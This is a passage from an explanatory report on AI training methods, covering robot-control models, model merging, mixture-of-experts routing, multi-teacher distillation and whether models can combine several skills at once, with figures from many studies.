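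RT-2 and RT-2-X allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and both started from web knowledge. Researchers tested both models on Google's robot, using skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8% when the researchers removed the other robot's recordings from its training data. On the earlier test with unfamiliar objects and rooms, RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. Adding data from other robots to a large network therefore brought new skills with little or no loss of existing ones.

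Developers have since made this kind of sharing routine. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that learns across robot bodies, and its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the successor to 1.5 as able to control robots ranging from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid.

### Keeping the action module's gradients out

Writing movements as tokens works poorly when a robot needs many commands per second. At 50 commands per second with seven numbers each, the network would have to produce 350 tokens every second. Successive commands are also nearly identical, so a network can get a low loss by copying the last one while learning little. A method called FAST compresses a stretch of movement into fewer tokens, which gives the network more to learn from each one, but the network still has to produce them one after another.

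The robotics company Physical Intelligence took another route with its model π0, attaching a small network called the action expert to a model that handles text and images. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a whole stretch of smooth movement. This is fast and doesn't require rounding to 256 values.

The expert begins training with random parameters, so its early errors are a poor guide to how the rest of the network should change. Their gradients still flow back into the language model and alter parameters that already work. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), also from Physical Intelligence, reports that π0 had trouble following instructions. Freezing the language model would protect it, but a frozen model didn't give the expert enough useful information, because the model had never learned what matters for controlling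 a robot.

The solution was to let the language model learn about movement from a different signal. Write θ for the language model's parameters and φ for the expert's. Training then minimises

L(θ, φ) = L_web(θ) + L_tokens(θ) + L_expert(stop(θ), φ),

where "stop" means that training treats θ as fixed when it calculates the gradient of that term. L_web is the loss on ordinary text and images, and L_tokens is the loss on movements written as FAST tokens. The expert can use everything the language model calculates, but its own errors change only φ. Once the robot is working, the expert alone produces the commands, so the slow tokens are needed only in training.

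Each part of this formula addresses a different kind of interference. The gradient stop keeps the expert's gradients from altering the language model, and training on web data guards against forgetting. Because the expert has its own parameters, the language model has less motor detail to store, but it still has to learn the movement tokens, so some competition for capacity remains.

In a table-clearing test, the insulated model and the FAST version of π0 both followed instructions well and trained equally quickly, but the FAST robot took twice as long to finish the task. Stopping the gradients improved instruction-following even without web data in the training mixture. This is good evidence that much of the damage came from how developers had attached the action module. It is indirect evidence about language, because following a request to pick up a cup uses only a small part of a language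 model's knowledge.

### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, as the company's most capable. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids there picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. One model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

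EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the 96% as a rate for pick-and-pack operations, which suggests that a success meant one part correctly picked and placed. If a container needs ten parts and errors are independent, the robot would fill about two in three containers without a mistake. Song Ziqiao (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. Song also quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly on the real line, so adding this one job to a general robot model took weeks.

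Results on other tasks were uneven. Zhidongxi's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with the previous model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

General-purpose language models can now control robots by writing programs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with a different layout and lighting.

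An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task. In chess, it had to play a checkmating move on the board and let go of the piece. In the coffee task, at least 150 millilitres of water had to pass through the dripper, with no more than 5% spilled. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Half of Astra's successes came from three tasks that it never failed: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a moving cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and across 90 attempts they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

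This result isn't comparable with the 96% from the factories, where a robot had trained for one job. But it is relevant to the interference claim. The models learned without any change to their parameters, as did the Gemini agents that beat *Minecraft*, so the robot tasks could not have damaged their other abilities.

A language model's performance also depends on how much of the movement it has to work out for itself. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. In a simulated contest described in Xinzhiyuan's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model at manipulation, such as opening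 doors and pouring. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until it got a hint to use the handles.

Newer general models have narrowed that gap. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every dedicated robot model in its index of robot tests. Across 21 language models, coding skill correlated strongly with skill at robot control (rank correlation 0.81), but Astra did far better than its coding scores predicted. Playground suspects that developers have begun training such models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, the models' success with robots is only partly a by-product of their coding skill.

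Speed remains a serious weakness. In one test with real robots, the best language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

### Was it costly because it came third?

A network built only to control robots has the same shortage of recordings, the same deadlines and the same growing errors as a general model, which suggests that action isn't hard mainly because it was added third. RT-1, for example, was built only to control robots, although it reused parts already trained on images and sentences. Collecting its robot recordings still took 13 robots 17 months.

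Action seems to have been easier to learn because it came after text and images. RT-2 succeeded with unfamiliar objects about twice as often as RT-1, and PaLM-E planned better after training on images. This is the opposite of the claim that each new domain takes more effort than the last, although RT-2 needed a far larger network to get its advantage.

The argument that each domain is harder to add than the last rests on damage to the earlier domains, and the evidence for that damage is thinner. PaLM-E's losses combine the effects of robot data, images and a lack of text. The π0 results show harm from adding action, but a change in training removed much of it without enlarging the network. Neither result would be expected if a third domain were harder to add simply because it came third. Data and timing therefore seem to explain most of the difficulty. A clearer test would train networks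 of equal size on text and images, on text and action, and on all three, then compare their language scores. The robot studies mostly report how often the robot succeeded, so a modest loss of language ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

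## Can separately trained specialists be joined into one system?

Developers who worry about interference can train a specialist for each domain and join the specialists afterwards. In his numerical model, Stuart Armstrong guessed that joining them would destroy most of each specialist's strength. Engineers have since tried keeping the specialists separate and passing messages between them, adding up their parameters, or training a new network to imitate them all.

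### Chains of modules

Before one network could learn many domains, engineers who wanted a broad system had to connect narrow programs. A voice assistant might need separate programs to turn speech into text, work out the request, look up facts, write the reply and speak it. Engineers linked such programs by routing messages between them, or through a blackboard, a shared store where each program posts its results and reads the others' results.

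Errors accumulate along a chain like this. If each of the five programs succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, the whole chain succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A chain of ten such programs would succeed 60% of the time. If errors aren't independent, the chain of five does much better only when the programs tend to fail on the same requests. Its success rate is 75% if no two errors ever coincide and 95% if they always do.

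For a chain of programs to succeed 95% of the time, each program has to succeed 97.5% of the time in a chain of two, 99.0% in a chain of five and 99.5% in a chain of ten. Each added program therefore makes the rest of the system harder to build, because all the earlier programs have to become more reliable. But this applies only when every request needs every program. A system with separate modules for chess and French has no such chain, because a request in French never reaches the chess module.

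Connecting the modules also takes work. A shared format reduces that work, because ten modules then need ten adapters instead of 45 direct links. *ImageBind* similarly reduced the work by linking every other type of data to images. But modules can pass on only what the format can express. A plain transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, and it doesn't show when the speech program scored two words as almost equally likely.

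Language models that call tools use text as the shared format. Developers give the model a written description of each tool, such as a calculator or a chess program. The model writes a request, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is reading. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a request layout that puts the tool's name and each input between tags, which reduced errors. Adding a chess program this way changes none of the model's parameters, so it can't damage the model's knowledge of French.

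A model can also check a tool's result and try again, which a fixed chain can't do. If it detected every failure and its second attempt were independent of the first, five steps that each work 95% of the time would all succeed 98.8% of the time. Real models miss some failures, so the true figure is between that and 77%, the rate without retries.

Some developers are moving the work of separate modules into the main model. Chatbots often use a small separate model to decide whether a question needs a web search, or to write a title for the conversation. DeepSeek gave these jobs to its main model. Users wait less because that model has already processed the conversation, and engineers have one fewer model to maintain.

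### Adding up parameters

Model merging combines specialists without further training. It requires specialists with the same network design, and they normally start from the same model. Write θ₀ for the parameters of the starting model and θᵢ for those of specialist i. The method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds up the specialists' changes and scales the total by a number λ:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ × Σ (θᵢ − θ₀).

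With n specialists and λ = 1/n, this is the plain average of their parameters. In a network with one parameter that starts at 0, merging specialists at 1 and −1 returns the parameter to 0. Two specialists in a large network may have changed mostly different parameters, and the sum can then keep both sets of changes.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce the cancelling. The method keeps only the largest 20% of each specialist's changes. For each parameter, it then compares the total increase with the total decrease and averages only the changes in the larger direction. If three specialists changed a parameter by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.2, the result is +0.5, while a plain average gives +0.27. The table shows average scores on the specialists' own tasks.

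| Tasks | Separate specialists | One network trained on all tasks | TIES-Merging | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language tasks | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 59.6 |
| Eight image tasks | 94.2 | 93.5 | 86.0 | 79.6 |

One network of the same size could learn all the tasks almost as well as the specialists, so the 8 to 12 points lost in merging were due to the arithmetic used to merge them, not a lack of capacity. In another test, with eleven language tasks, TIES-Merging scored 66.4 against the specialists' 71.4. When the researchers instead took the direction of each change from a jointly trained model, the merged model scored 72.0. This suggests that most of the damage came from choosing wrong directions, though the method isn't practical because anyone who has the jointly trained model doesn't need the merged one.

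With two tasks, TIES-Merging lost almost no performance. With more tasks, performance fell and the share of parameters with conflicting changes grew. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) then merged up to eight specialists built from Google's PaLM-2 models. A score of 1 means the merged model matches each specialist on its own task. These are the results for models with 8 billion parameters.

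| Starting model | One specialist | Two merged | Eight merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Also trained to follow instructions | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

With the weaker starting model, joining the second specialist to the first lowered the score by 0.34, and each of the next six lowered it by 0.045 on average. With the better starting model, the drops were 0.09 and less than 0.01. The total loss grows as specialists are added, but the second does far more damage than a typical later one, which is the opposite of the claim that each added domain does more damage than the last. The comparison is rough because the scores include the newly added tasks as well as the earlier ones. Merging larger models usually caused less loss.

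A later study is easy to misread as showing that merging gets better with every specialist. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using specialists in nine domains such as algebra, chemistry and code. The average loss over all nine domains followed

L = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where k is the number of specialists, L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, and A and b are fitted constants. If b is close to zero, the second specialist lowers the loss by A/2, the third by A/6 and the ninth by A/72. Six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement that nine did. But the average over nine domains can improve while each domain falls further behind its own specialist, so this law doesn't measure interference. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) also found that gains from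 the best merging methods stopped after about six models at most.

Better specialists don't always make a better merged model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image specialists averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048. But with several merging methods, models made from the 256-step specialists were about 3% more accurate than those made from the 2,048-step ones. A developer may therefore have to choose between the best separate specialists and the best merged model.

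Merging has worked well enough for at least one commercial model. *Command A* (2025), from the company Cohere, reports that a simple weighted sum of specialists with 111 billion parameters performed 1.8% worse on average than the specialists, with the largest drop in code.

### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

A mixture-of-experts network sounds like a panel of specialists, with one expert for law, another for French and so on. But developers usually train all the experts together and don't assign them subjects. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small part called the router scores every expert for the current token. The token goes to the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

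y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where x is the token's current embedding, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The model in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has 47 such layers with 256 experts each, and every token uses 8 experts per layer. A single token therefore passes through 376 experts, but uses only 15 billion of the model's 309 billion parameters. This design provides a lot of capacity without the expense of using all of it for every token.

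In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula chooses the experts from the token's identity alone, so the word "cell" goes to the same experts in a biology paper and in a prison novel. Other layers use learned routers, but those don't sort text neatly by subject either. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated an earlier test on a newer model and found that most experts received tokens from the various text sources at close to the ordinary rate. Experts dedicated to one source would have received its tokens at many times that rate. One explanation is that an expert covers many small, unrelated topics. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the later layers mostly performed narrow operations, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting, whatever the subject of the text.

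A single expert can serve several domains while containing units that matter mainly for one. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared which units within the experts were most important for different kinds of text. Even when the comparison used only tokens that occurred in all 18 groups of text, to rule out differences in vocabulary, the overlap between important units was 37 to 43 percentage points higher within a domain than between domains.

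The router also affects how experts divide the work. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), networks that make one routing decision for a whole input tend to group experts by topic, while networks that route each token separately divide the work more finely. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a partial exception, a small model with a modified router in which one expert handled 78% of code tokens and 65% of mathematical ones. Developers can also build a mixture from specialists that were trained separately. *Open-MOPD* (2026) mentions a method that uses the specialists' feed-forward layers as the experts and routes tokens among them.

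### One student, many teachers

Since late 2025, several developers have instead used distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce what teacher networks do. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one version. DeepSeek used large-scale RL to turn copies of one pretrained model into specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work, as well as models for writing and general questions. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model. After training on these examples, it did only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. This RL stage combined reasoning, agent work and human preferences, because training on them in separate stages risked catastrophic forgetting.

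Xiaomi changed how the student learns. Its developers first gave a general model ordinary supervised training, and then made specialists from it, mostly with RL. In the last stage, the student writes its own answers and the specialist for that domain grades every token. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the mathematics specialist gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gave it 10%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is −1.4. Ordinary RL often gives a single reward for a whole answer, so the student gets much more information about where it went wrong from this method's reward for each token. The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to reduce forgetting.

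| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

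Xiaomi published twelve such comparisons. The student beat the best teacher on eight of them but was 0.2 points worse on average. In the seven where the best teacher was a separate specialist, the student gained 91% of the specialists' total improvement, and nearly all of the shortfall came from web research. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, so the 3.9-point drop is a loss of existing ability. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the method as preserving the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, which is true of most of these tests but not all.

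DeepSeek adopted a similar method for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced the mixed RL stage entirely and distilled more than ten specialists into one student. The student minimises

L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i),

where wᵢ is the importance of teacher i. DeepSeek calculates the divergence over every token the student could have written, not just the one it chose, because this makes training more stable.

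The number of specialists varies. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model with two, one for reasoning and one for agent work. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four and *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists further examples. The method is also used in models that handle images. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 can include a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, which keeps the student stable on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior.

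One domain can also dominate the others during distillation. *Open-MOPD* attributes this imbalance partly to differences in answer length and in the gap between the student and each teacher. A domain with longer answers supplies more tokens, so it can influence the student more.

### Losses outside the training tasks

A student model can match its teachers on the tasks it was trained on and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained 8-billion-parameter students on several sets of mathematics problems. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training problems. On harder competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from.

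The teachers were partly responsible for the loss, because specialist training had made them worse at the harder problems too. But even with a larger teacher that was better at most of those problems, the student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the familiar tests and still ended up 3.7% below its starting point on the harder ones. The loss disappeared only when the researchers combined better teachers with broader training data. Commercial developers probably use much broader data than these experiments did, so their models may forget less, but comparing those models with the specialists on the specialists' own tests wouldn't show how much they forget.

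With two or three sets of problems, mixed RL lowered scores on the harder tests by 15.7 points on average, while distillation lowered them by 11.2.

### Is interference the reason for training specialists first?

Developers often give interference as their reason for using this method. Xiaomi wanted to avoid a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes others worse. DeepSeek wanted to avoid the losses that often come with merging parameters or with mixed RL. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model small enough to run on a phone, adds that training on one domain after another could make the result depend on the order of the domains.

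Some measurements support them. In *RM-OPD* (2026), models that learned to judge answers in mathematics, code and safety through mixed RL performed worse than separately trained specialists, which the developers attribute to opposing gradients. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that during mixed RL, improving different abilities repeatedly required conflicting parameter changes.

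Direct comparisons suggest the penalty is often small. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model into separate specialists in mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and agent work, then joined them in several ways.

| Method | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| Each domain's own specialist | 60.2 |
| Plain average of parameters | 53.7 |
| TIES-Merging | 61.0 |
| Distillation | 61.6 |
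| Mixed RL, without specialists | 61.2 |

Every method except the plain average did slightly better than the specialists, and the differences between those methods are too small to rank them. Mixed RL needed 58% of the computing time that the specialists and distillation took together. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) summarises another comparison, in which the average scores of merging, mixed RL and distillation differed by at most 1.4 points, but their scores on single tests differed by up to 8.6 points. A developer who cares about one domain may therefore have good reason to prefer one method even when the averages are almost equal.

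The method is probably popular partly because it is convenient. Each team can choose its own data, rewards and training schedule, and Xiaomi points out that developers can add a new teacher without rebuilding the rest of the process. The spread of distillation is therefore good evidence that developers find training all domains together awkward, but only weak evidence that training on one domain badly harms performance in others.

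The MiMo result is stronger evidence about capacity. The student is as large as each of the specialists made from it, and it came close to matching nearly all of them, so a lack of capacity can't explain most of whatever interference the developers had met in mixed training. But the comparison gives only the total drop in performance for one set of teachers, so it doesn't show whether a further specialist would cause a larger drop than the last.

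Joining the specialists also took relatively little processor time. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training the five specialists took 15,779 hours of processor time, from 1,141 for science to 6,404 for code. Distilling them into one model took another 1,452 hours, about 8% of the total. Most of the processor time needed to add a domain went into training its specialist, which would have taken just as long if the specialists had never been joined.

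## Is using several abilities together harder than having each one?

A system that has every ability a task needs can still fail at the task because any one of those abilities may fail. If five abilities each work 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all five work together about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Only a success rate below 59% would suggest that combining the abilities is hard in itself.

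### What independence predicts

If each ability works with probability p, a task that needs k of them succeeds with probability pᵏ.

| Each ability alone | Two together | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Each added ability multiplies the success rate by the same p. If p is 90%, the second ability lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points and the fifth by 6.6. Combining abilities gets progressively harder only if p falls as more are added.

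Some results match this baseline. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes a set of mathematics problems that each need two skills from different areas, such as calculating areas and recognising prime numbers. A model's success rate on these problems was close to the square of its rate on the ordinary problems the skills came from, so a model that solved 50% of the ordinary problems solved about 25% of the combined ones.Aside from the difficulty of each skill, combining them seems to have added no further difficulty.

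*AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on problems that need a commonsense step and then a mathematical one. Models could usually solve both steps separately but solved the whole problem only 51% of the time, a gap of 29%. The comparison uses the same problems for the steps and the whole, so it doesn't assume that success on one step is independent of success on the other. Models trained with RL to reason had as large a gap as the others, whereas people without special expertise had almost no gap.

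### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), an early test, directly varied the number of skills a model had to combine. It drew k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor, red herring and simple logical inference, along with a topic such as sewing. The model had to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences and show all k skills. A grading model, usually GPT-4, gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The table shows how often each model's best of three tries earned all k + 3 points.

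| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

GPT-4 did worse with five skills than its result for pairs would suggest, assuming it succeeds or fails at each skill independently. The expected success rate for five skills is 86% if its three tries always succeeded or failed together, and 64% if the tries were independent of one another. The actual rate was 36%.

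But each added skill was not clearly harder to include than the one before. Each skill after the second multiplied GPT-4's success rate by between 0.69 and 0.81, with no steady trend. The length limit may have hidden some increase in difficulty, because it allowed more text per skill in larger sets, from half a sentence for pairs to five sixths of a sentence for sets of six. With six skills, the GPT-4 answers that fell short of full marks still showed between four and five of the skills on average.

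Scores on other tests did not reliably predict scores on this one. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but succeeded on only 6% of pairs, compared with 28% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some models to do well on the leaderboard.

They also estimated whether GPT-4 was just repeating combinations from its training text. In a stricter version of the test, GPT-4 succeeded with 12% of the five-skill combinations, and they calculated that at most 7% of the combinations could have appeared in a large collection of web text. If that collection resembles GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, at least two fifths of the combinations it succeeded with were new.

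### Learning to combine

A model can have individual skills and still need practice combining them. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained small models on GPT-4 texts that had earned full marks. These are LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's results on literary and rhetorical skills.

| Skills per training text | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
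| No extra training | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| One | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| One to three | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

Training on single skills raised success with one skill to 87% but did not improve success with pairs. If the skills were independent, the model would have succeeded with 57% to 76% of pairs, depending again on how alike the three tries are, but it succeeded with 15%. Part of the shortfall may come from the length limit, which was one sentence for both one skill and two. After training on texts with up to three skills, the model succeeded with 51% of pairs, compared with the 61% to 79% expected if the skills were independent. It also improved with four skills, although none of its training texts combined that many.

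The improvement carried over to other kinds of skill. Reasoning and commonsense skills appeared in the training texts only one at a time, but success at combining three of them rose from 4% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a "meta-skill" of combining. Developers evidently don't have to teach every combination separately, which matters for generality because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as skills are added. The 53 skills that appeared together in training form 23,426 possible triples, and the model saw at most 3,603 of them.

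### Why larger models should combine more

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason to expect that larger models can combine more skills. The theory makes three main assumptions:

- Understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list.
- A model's errors on multiple-choice questions about the text closely track its excess loss, which is the part of its prediction loss that a perfect model would avoid.
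- Excess loss roughly halves when the model and its training data both become ten times larger, as measured scaling laws suggest.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Because each text combines skills at random, the mistakes can't be concentrated in a large group of skills, so if each text uses enough skills, most skills must have an error rate not far above 10%. Suppose also that making the model and its data ten times larger reduces mistakes to 5% of texts. If these texts are joined at random in twos, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text can be treated as a set of random pairs of skills, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs that the smaller model had for single skills. After another tenfold increase, the guarantee holds for sets of four.

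The number of skills a model can combine at a given level therefore doubles with each tenfold increase in size. Combining k skills as well as the original model used one takes a model about k^3.3 times as large. That is 10 times for two skills, 38 times for three and 100 times for four, so each added skill requires a larger increase in size than the last. This supports the progressive claim for abilities used together, but not for abilities a model merely has.

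The theory gives only a guaranteed minimum, so real models may need less growth than this. Zhao and colleagues made a model much better at combining skills without enlarging it. Real text also doesn't mix skills at random; few pages combine chess with French, for example. The theory is about understanding text that uses several skills, which may be easier than writing it.

### Can reinforcement learning teach combination?

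Later experiments used artificial skills, so that models could not have seen the combinations before. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned what each function does. The researchers then trained it further in several ways and tested it on functions they had left out of this further training.

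| Second stage | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | – | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |
| Supervised training on pairs | – | 15% | under 3% | – |

At 90% success on single functions, a model whose errors were independent would succeed on 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. The model trained on single functions did far worse because it mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting and most often failed by getting one of the functions wrong. Its success rate roughly halved with a third function and halved again with a fourth, so here too each addition cut the rate by about the same proportion.

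The ability to combine skills also carried over to a number game in which the model has to reach a target by arithmetic. In a model that had already learned the basics of the game, RL on strings raised success with three numbers from 17% to 35%. A model without the basics failed completely.

Several studies have found that training on separate skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at individual mathematical skills, but the models rarely solved problems that required two of those skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, with RL on sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, while training on sequences also improved single operations.

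They attribute this asymmetry to errors that build up over a sequence and to intermediate states that rarely occur when a model trains on single operations. The effect was greatest in tasks with branches whose results the model had to merge later. A model trained on single steps did almost perfectly on those steps but almost always failed these larger tasks. Some of this drop could occur simply because the chances of success at each step multiply, and the larger tasks have many more steps.

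RL also needs some successes to reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly on four nested functions stayed below 3%. A model that first had supervised practice at combining functions started at about 40%, and RL raised this to about 50% with half the training budget. Supervised practice also helped in Zhao and colleagues' work, so the poor result in the table above is not a general rule. The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that models learned long, lopsided solutions later than ones that divided the work evenly.

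Researchers disagree about whether RL creates anything new in such cases. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on worked examples of arithmetic problems with two to five steps, then used RL on problems with six to nine. RL raised accuracy to at least 95% when the examples included both working forwards and working backwards. If they included only one of these methods, accuracy levelled off at 50% to 60%, and RL never produced the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL selects and improves methods a model already has. The model in the string experiments had seen no worked examples of nesting, which favours the view that it learned something new, though it may have seen other kinds of nested functions in pretraining.

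### How current models do

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on following between 1 and 12 rules in one answer, and a program checked each rule. The strongest model's success rate fell below half at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would also follow all of them less than half the time once there were seven (0.9⁶ is 53% and 0.9⁷ is 48%), so the result in the title isn't by itself evidence of a special difficulty. But models did get worse at individual rules as the number of rules grew, and the decline per added rule was twice as large for rules about structure as for rules about word choice. The study attributes this to having to keep track of some rules throughout an answer. It found little interaction between particular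 rules, so choosing rules that go well together didn't help.

In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test from November with long conversations and many rules, models satisfied only 37.5% of individual rules on average. If success on each rule were independent, a model with that success rate would satisfy two rules together 14% of the time. Much of the failure on whole tasks therefore comes from failure on individual rules, although the 37.5% may already reflect some of the difficulty of combining them.

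*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) helps separate having a skill from using it with others by testing the same skill alone and inside a long task that mixes skills. Every leading model did worse in the mixed task, by 4% to 10%, with the largest drops in planning. Small drops compound over several steps. If accuracy on each of five steps fell from 90% to 84%, the chance of getting all five right would fall from 59% to 42%. As tasks mixed skills more, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a few points, while smaller models lost more. Newer versions have since replaced those three and may lose even less.

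Tests that vary the number of domains are harder to interpret. In *T1-Bench* (2026), AI agents handling customer requests did much worse on requests that involved more domains, especially four or more. But each domain also brought extra tools, and food and dining alone was harder than several combinations. *XDomainBench* (2026) combined up to four fields of knowledge in a task. Going from one field to two lowered average scores by 17% or 26%, depending on the measure, though some pairs, such as biology and medicine, seemed to help each other. In *NatureBench* (2026), nine of ten agents did worse on research tasks that crossed disciplines, but there were only 15 such tasks and they may have been harder in other ways.

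Evidence about combining four or more domains is scarce, partly because few tests require so many. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that only 8.5% of the examples in existing agent tests span more than three work domains.

### Combining abilities and doing two things at once

Doing two separate tasks at the same time, such as talking while pouring coffee, raises a different problem from combining abilities in one piece of work, such as writing a chess program with French instructions. In a series of papers that includes *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), Musslick, Cohen, Petri and colleagues found that when tasks share internal representations, a network learns them faster but can perform fewer of them at once.

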